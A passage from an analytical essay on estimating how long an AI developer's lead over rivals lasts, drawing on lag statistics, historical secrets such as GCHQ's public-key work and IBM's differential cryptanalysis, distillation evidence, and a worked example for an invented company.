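Open-weight developers had matched three of the nine models, after 202, 256 and 286 days. Correcting for the six unmatched models leaves the median at 256 days, because all six had been public for less than 202 days. That was too short a time to show whether rivals were matching new models any faster.

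#### Why secrecy can break the estimate

The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that a case that drops out of observation is as likely to be matched later as one that stays in. That would be false if, for example, researchers lost interest in discoveries that looked too difficult to match. The estimate would then rely too heavily on easy discoveries and make the lag look too short.

The estimate also assumes that discoveries made at different times have similar lags. Unmatched discoveries tend to be recent, so the estimate uses older cases to infer how long rivals will take to match them. If rivals have become faster, the estimated lag will be too long.

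Secret matches cause a different problem, because a rival may already have matched a discovery marked "unmatched". Suppose that in month 3 a rival privately matched the discovery that seemed unmatched after 6 months. The matches would then have come after 2, 3, 4 and 7 months, and the median would fall from 7 months to 4, so one hidden match in five cases would undo the whole correction.

Public lags run until a rival publishes its match, so an earlier match that the rival kept secret doesn't affect them. An estimate of internal lags should instead give each match a range of dates. For example, if a rival announced a match in month 7 after a delay of one to six months, the match happened between months 1 and 6. Running the calculation once with the earliest dates and once with the latest shows how much the unknown delays matter, but it still leaves out matches that rivals never announced.

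For independent matches, observation has to end on the day the leader publishes. But a company may publish because it suspects a rival is close. In that case, observation stops just before many independent matches would have happened, and the estimated lag is too long.

### Secrets whose dates came out later

For some secret discoveries outside AI, it is now known when the discovery was made privately and when others matched it publicly. The gap between the two dates shows how long a lead can last when the leader publishes nothing.

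#### Public-key cryptography

Public-key cryptography lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, proved in a secret report of January 1970 that this was possible. His proof used lookup tables that were far too large to build. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a workable method in November 1973, based on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number.

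In 1976 two American researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published the same general idea. *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, a US government profile, confirms that they did not know of the British work when they published. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published RSA, a close relative of Cocks's method, in April 1977. GCHQ said nothing publicly until December 1997.

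The dates of the reports and papers come from Ellis, in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*:

| Discovery | GCHQ's secret date | Public match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general idea | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| An RSA-type method | 20 November 1973 | 4 April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | Between January 1974 and 10 August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months to 2 years 10 months |

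The range for key exchange is wide because Malcolm Williamson, the GCHQ mathematician who discovered it, wrote it up "much later than he thought of it", according to Ellis. The academics must also have had their results before publishing them, so the internal lags were somewhat shorter than the table shows.

Judging by publication dates alone, Diffie and Hellman were 21 and a half years ahead of GCHQ. Accounting for the almost 28 years GCHQ kept its discovery secret reverses the order.

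These dates depend on GCHQ's own account. Campbell's *Going to War over Prime Numbers* reports that Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, complained that the agency had released only retyped versions of the reports, so historians could not tell whether anyone had changed them. Diffie nevertheless accepted that Ellis's claim was probably correct in substance. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* reports that the agency's director later published two papers Ellis wrote in 1970.

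GCHQ gained little from being first. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that the agency never understood what it had discovered. Armies distribute keys through a chain of command and seldom need to send secret messages to strangers, so the main use of the discovery did not occur to them. The first military device to use public-key cryptography came out in the 1980s, long after academics had explained the technique.

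Secrecy probably also slowed GCHQ down. The agency took almost four years to get from Ellis's proof to a workable method of the RSA type, while academics needed ten months after Diffie and Hellman's first paper. Williamson wrote in 1976 that he had come to doubt the whole theory and needed help from someone who knew more number theory. Campbell points out that an academic could have asked the best mathematicians in the world. The secret group also wasn't ahead in everything. Ellis acknowledges that it had not anticipated another public-key scheme, based on the knapsack problem.

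#### Differential cryptanalysis

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which became a US national standard in 1977. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that his team at IBM had known by 1974 of a powerful code-breaking technique now called differential cryptanalysis. It involves encrypting pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studying how the difference changes during encryption. Some patterns occur more often than by chance, and they reveal parts of the key.

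The IBM team chose the lookup tables inside DES to resist this attack. After talks with the US National Security Agency, IBM kept its reasons secret because explaining them would have revealed the technique.

Public researchers rediscovered it in stages. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas against another cipher in 1988, the year Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began to study the technique. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and papers by Biham and Shamir soon followed. The lag was about 14 years to the start of Biham and Shamir's work and 16 years to the first full publication.

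Outsiders could study every step of DES from 1977, yet they took 13 more years to publish the technique that had shaped its design. A company can evidently sell a product and still keep the method behind it secret for a long time, at least when few people know what to look for.

Biham and Shamir (1993) write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that IBM's team kept its knowledge of differential cryptanalysis secret until after the two of them had published the technique. If nobody had rediscovered it, the public might still not know that IBM had it. Coppersmith, a member of IBM's team, also refused to tell them whether it was the strongest attack on DES that his team knew.

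Disclosed secrets are a biased sample. Secrets that outsiders have never matched are less likely to come out, so the longest leads may be missing. But historians are more likely to write about a lead of 16 years than one of two months, which favors long leads. Nobody knows which bias is stronger.

#### Privately held software flaws

Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a larger set of secrets for RAND, an American research institute. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* uses data on more than 200 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. A private group had collected the exploits between 2002 and 2016. All the flaws were zero-days, meaning no public fix existed when the group found them.

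In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the group's stockpile. The share was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years. Flaws lasted an average of 6.9 years after the group discovered them. A quarter lasted 1.5 years or less, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years.

More than half of the flaws were still secret when the data ended, so Ablon and Bogart used Kaplan–Meier curves and related methods to estimate how long flaws stay secret. Averaging only the flaws that had become public would have been misleading, as would taking the median of only the matched AI discoveries.

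Others in the business disagreed with the result. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Brown, of the exploit supplier Exodus, who put the average life closer to one year, with a maximum of three. The two estimates may describe different kinds of flaw. In the RAND data, flaws the group had bought from others lasted 1.4 years on average. A flaw for sale is already known to at least one other party, which might explain its shorter life.

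The RAND study could count only matches that became public. If a foreign government found the same flaw and kept quiet, the data would still show the flaw as secret. The 5.7% is therefore a minimum, and the real rate at which others found the same flaws could be much higher.

### Why AI leads may be shorter

These cases show that a lead of several years is possible, but they come from fields with much less direct competition. GCHQ's rivals were a few academics who did not know they were competing. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private and public researchers rarely find the same software flaws because they look for different things with different tools. The leading AI companies, by contrast, pursue similar abilities with similar methods and compare themselves on the same tests.

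AI companies also reveal more than GCHQ did, because they usually want to sell products based on their discoveries, and GCHQ sold none. Customers can see what a model does, and rivals can copy some of its abilities through distillation. Staff also sometimes leave for competitors. Secrecy would therefore protect an AI company's lead less well than it protected the design of DES.

Low rates of rediscovery can also make a secret seem more valuable than it is. Ablon and Bogart point out that there may be so many flaws that an attacker can usually find another way into a system without rediscovering the same one. In AI, similarly, a training method could stay secret for years while rivals reach the same scores by other means, so the idea lag would be long even though the capability lag was short.

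The comparison becomes more relevant if AI companies stop releasing their strongest models. Rivals would then have no outputs to copy and might not know what was possible, much like the academics before 1976. A large advance might also need more computing power than most rivals can afford, an obstacle the academics did not face in rediscovering public-key cryptography. Even then, I expect leads of many years mainly for methods nobody else is looking for, and much less often for general abilities that several rich companies are trying to build.

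## Estimating lead time from measured lags

A measured lag is the time that particular rivals took to match a discovery with the help and hardware they had. A developer with a new discovery may face rivals with less help or more hardware. To estimate its lead time, the developer can divide a past lag into parts, adjust the parts that would be longer or shorter this time, and add them up.

### The parts of a rival's delay

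A rival has to learn that something is possible, or at least come to suspect it. Then it has to work out how to do it and train a model. Counting from the leader's first internal use,

**internal lag = time until the rival starts + time to work out the method + time to train a model**

The wait before starting is zero or negative if the rival was already working on the same problem, as OpenAI probably was with GPT-5.5 when Anthropic's staff first used Claude Mythos Preview.

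Much of a lag can pass before the rival starts work, as most of Meta's 23-month lag behind GPT-3 did. A developer that expected a similar lead would be assuming that its rivals would also wait a year and a half before starting.

Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, published by Epoch AI, gives an example in which a fully informed rival spends three months on training, a figure chosen only as an illustration. In that time, the leader would gain another 3.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

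The actual time could be much shorter, because a rival can apply a new post-training method to a model it already has. It could also be longer if the first attempt fails or the rival's chips are in use for another run.

The time a rival needs to work out the method depends heavily on what it already knows. Langlois and Robertson (1996), in *Stop Crying over Spilt Knowledge*, argue that much technical knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and can't easily write it down. A company without the relevant skills may get little use from a blueprint, while a skilled competitor may need only a small hint. The leading AI companies are skilled competitors, so a leak between them would probably save more time than a leak to a newcomer.

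### Why a well-kept secret could last longer

In most of the cases with measured lags, rivals saw a public demonstration before they caught up. A demonstration can make a large difference. Langlois and Robertson describe how Hewlett-Packard and Atari turned down the idea of a personal computer when Steve Wozniak and Steve Jobs offered it to them. After the Apple II sold well, several firms tried to imitate the idea, though doing so was still expensive. For GPT-3, Cottier roughly estimated that the public demonstration helped rivals catch up six months sooner.

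Rivals can also study a model they are able to use, but they probably learn more about its abilities than about how the developer trained it. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked research executives in 130 lines of business to rate the effectiveness of ways to learn about competitors' technology, on a scale from 1 to 7. Taking a product apart scored 4.83 for learning about new products but only 4.07 for new manufacturing processes, and a training method is more like a process. Even so, secrecy can't prevent rivals from doing independent research, which received the highest average score for both products and processes.

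#### How much rivals gain from a model's outputs

Distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs, may be the biggest help that rivals would lose if a model were kept fully secret. Ho's evidence includes the Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Parameters in use at once | MATH | GPQA |
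|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Ho estimates that distillation let the Qwen models reach their GPQA scores with several times less pre-training compute than they would otherwise have needed, and their MATH scores with at least a hundred times less. Ho is suspicious of such a large difference between the two tests and looks for broader evidence.

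One broader example is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so it could have reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. Ho also thinks it plausible that OpenAI's "mini" models are several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

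That comparison makes the small model look better than it is, as Ho acknowledges. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, GPT-5 mini scored 145.9 on the ECI and GPT-5 scored 150.0. The difference equals about three and a half months of frontier progress.

A rival doesn't need an enormous amount of text to distil a model. Ho calculates that the R1 examples came to about 4 billion tokens. The Chinese company MiniMax, which Anthropic accused of distilling Claude, may have collected 100 billion if it had 10 million exchanges averaging 10,000 tokens each.

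Ho gives several reasons not to expect too much from distillation:

- Small models retain less of what the original could do, as the GPQA scores show.
- Leading companies can keep their best models private or sell them only to chosen customers.
- To reason well on many kinds of task, a model usually also needs to learn by trial and error, so the rival still has to build the systems for that.

Ho tentatively concludes that distillation lets a company come close to the general abilities of frontier models with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

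A developer that hides a training method but releases the model would therefore still give rivals some of this help.

#### Help from suppliers

Companies that sell training data may help rivals catch up. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* relays an off-the-record account in which a leading laboratory pays about $10 million for expertly labelled data that the seller may not resell for one or two months. Chinese laboratories then allegedly buy part of the same data for $1–2 million. The account is unverified, and the newsletter notes that the Chinese companies also do a great deal of their own training and engineering. If the account is accurate, part of the measured lag is the length of the resale ban, and a method that relies on purchased data would be harder to keep secret.

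Without any of this help, rivals might take much longer than the measured AI lags. The academics who rediscovered GCHQ's methods had no such help and took years, though they also had less reason to hurry.

### Why measured lags may be too long

Many published estimates of the gap compare companies with very different amounts of computing power. According to Ho, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. The lag of a company with so much less compute is a poor guide to how soon a rich competitor could match a discovery.

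Ho doubts that poorer companies could make up for a tenfold disadvantage by copying ideas. Copying narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, and leading companies also read their competitors' papers and hire their staff. Some ideas are worth more to a company that can train larger models. Ho's example is the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has evidently not spared them the work of finding out what succeeds.

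For a sense of scale, Ho cites an economic estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%, but acknowledges that market value isn't directly comparable with computing power. The essay's evidence is limited overall, and Ho says a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could let a poorer company catch up.

The ECI results give a rough idea of how much shorter a lag could be if rivals were richer. Other leading companies and open-weight developers had both matched three of the leading models, and the companies were almost six months faster on average. Unequal computing power could explain much of that difference, but so could different goals.

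Followers sometimes aim to build a cheap model rather than the best one. Ho notes that many of the most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, are Chinese. This overstates their popularity, because most people who use Claude don't go through OpenRouter. A company whose cheap model reached the leader's old score after eight months might have reached it sooner if it had been trying to. An important discovery could also change a follower's priorities, and the old lag would then overestimate how long the follower needs to catch up.

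The two corrections apply to different rivals. A secret could last longer than the usual four to eight months against a poorer company that depends on distillation. For a rival with equal resources, a better starting estimate is the one or two months that leading developers have typically taken to match one another's public models.

### How quickly other industries' technology leaked

The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms for a study published in 1985, because nobody had systematically measured how fast technical information reached competitors. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Details of what a new product or process was and how it worked generally leaked within about a year.

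News of a decision would shorten a rival's wait before starting, and detailed information would help it work out the method. Neither figure includes the time to build a match. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2004) points out that imitation takes extra time because it is costly, and cites an earlier finding that it costs about two-thirds as much as the original innovation. Mansfield's later review, *Microeconomic Policy and Technological Change*, cites a study in which competitors had imitated 60% of successful patented innovations within four years. Many firms therefore seem to have known how a rival's product worked years before anyone copied it.

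The survey is only a loose guide to AI because it is about forty years old, relies on what firms reported, and averages over very different technologies. A year is longer than most of the recent gaps between AI models. If AI methods took that long to leak, rivals would often reach the same scores through their own research before learning how the leader had done it. This would fit the survey by Levin and colleagues, in which executives rated independent research highly.

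An average lag also can't predict when a particular secret will leak. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at 11 American steel producers. At ten of them, staff routinely exchanged technical know-how with people at other firms, sometimes direct competitors. Engineers were supposed to hold back anything vital. One firm kept a minor rolling technique to itself for several years and earned an extra $140 a ton from it, until its production staff explained it to a competitor at an industry meeting.

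Lags measured from citations are even longer. According to the abstract of *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, the typical lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. But those are the lags at which citations are most common. The first rival may use an idea much earlier, in which case these figures would greatly overstate the lead time.

### What a month's lead is worth

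Reasoning models raised the frontier's pace on the ECI from 6 to 14 points a year, so a four-month lead now equals 4.7 points instead of 2. A 4.7-point gap is slightly smaller than the one between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which came out six months apart.

The ratio depends on the date chosen for the acceleration. In an older analysis, Epoch AI dated it to April 2024 and found that progress became 1.9 times as fast, compared with 2.3 times in the newer data. By either estimate, a month's lead now represents about twice as much progress as it did in 2023.

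Customers choosing between two models today care more about the difference in ability than the lag in months. But for a company that wants to stop improving its models and use its lead for safety work, how long the rival will take to catch up matters more. A 4.7-point lead would last four months if the rival gained 14 points a year, but more than nine months if it gained 6.

### Will AI researchers lengthen leads?

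AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, and they could help either the leaders or their rivals. Ho expects them to favour the leaders, which can run more copies of better models. In April 2026 Ho thought the benefit was perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and that this would probably change within a few years. The gap could then widen even if the difference in computing power stayed the same.

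Followers can also use AI. They can buy access to the leaders' released models or run open-weight ones, and use them to search for a method that a competitor has shown to exist. This would help them work out the method sooner, but they would still have to wait for a training run. Suppose a rival needs six months to work out a method and three to train a model. Doubling the speed of its research would cut the total from nine months to six.

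The table compares these possibilities one year after a change of pace. The leader starts 7 points ahead, and both companies gain 14 points a year at first.

| What AI speeds up | Gap in points | Backward-looking gap | Forward-looking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither company | 7 | 6 months | 6 months |
| Only the leader, to 28 points a year | 21 | 9 months | 18 months |
| Both companies, to 28 points a year | 7 | 3 months | 3 months |

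If only the leader speeds up, its real lead triples, but the backward-looking gap that most studies publish grows by half. If both speed up equally, the leader's advantage in ability stays the same, but the rival reaches the leader's current level in half the time.

Both outcomes could happen at once. The richest companies all have strong models of their own to use for research, so their leads over one another, measured in months, may get shorter. Their leads over companies with little computing power may get longer, especially if the richest companies stop releasing their best models.

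### A worked estimate for a secret method

Suppose Alder, the invented company from earlier, discovers a training method that adds 5 points to a model's ECI score. It uses the method only in models for its own staff, and at first nobody outside the company knows about it. Three rivals have as much computing power as Alder, want the same abilities, and would be level with Alder if it hadn't found the method.

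| Part of a rival's delay | Shortest | Longest | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until it starts | 0 months | 12 months | It may already be working on the problem, or hear nothing until an outline leaks after a year, roughly as in Mansfield's survey |
| Working out the method | 1 month | 6 months | Anthropic reportedly needed two weeks for reasoning models after seeing o1; an academic group took six and a half months to partly rebuild AlphaFold 2 from an outline |
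| Training a model | 1 month | 6 months | It may be able to add the method to an existing model, or need twice Ho's three months because a run fails |
| **Total** | **2 months** | **24 months** | |

If every total from 2 to 24 months is equally likely, a single rival has an even chance of having the method within 13 months. But Alder stops being the only company with the method as soon as any of the three rivals succeeds. If the rivals' times are independent, the chance that none has the method after t months is

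((24 − t) / 22)³

This gives a 50% chance of a first match within 6.5 months, and a 90% chance of one between 2.4 and 15.9 months. In practice, rivals read the same papers and hire from the same pool of researchers, so they would tend to be fast or slow together. The median time to a first match should therefore be between 6.5 and 13 months.

Alder's lead in ability would be shorter. Rivals gaining 14 points a year through their ordinary work would close Alder's 5-point lead in 4.3 months, even without finding the method. If the rivals' times to find the method are independent, there is also a 28% chance that one of them finds it before then. Alder could therefore spend two to four months on safety work without improving its models before a rival caught up, and four is more likely than two. If Alder kept improving at the same pace as its rivals, it would stay 5 points ahead until one of them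 had the method.

The result depends heavily on how much the method is worth and how fast the rivals improve. If the rivals' ordinary progress doubled to 28 points a year, they would catch up in 2.1 months. If the method were worth 10 points and the rivals kept their original pace, ordinary progress would take 8.6 months to close the gap, with about a two-in-three chance that a rival found the method before then.

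Keeping the discovery's existence secret also lengthens Alder's lead. If Alder announced its success on the first day without explaining the method, and all three rivals started immediately, the longest total would fall from 24 months to 12, and the median time to a first match from 6.5 months to 4.1.
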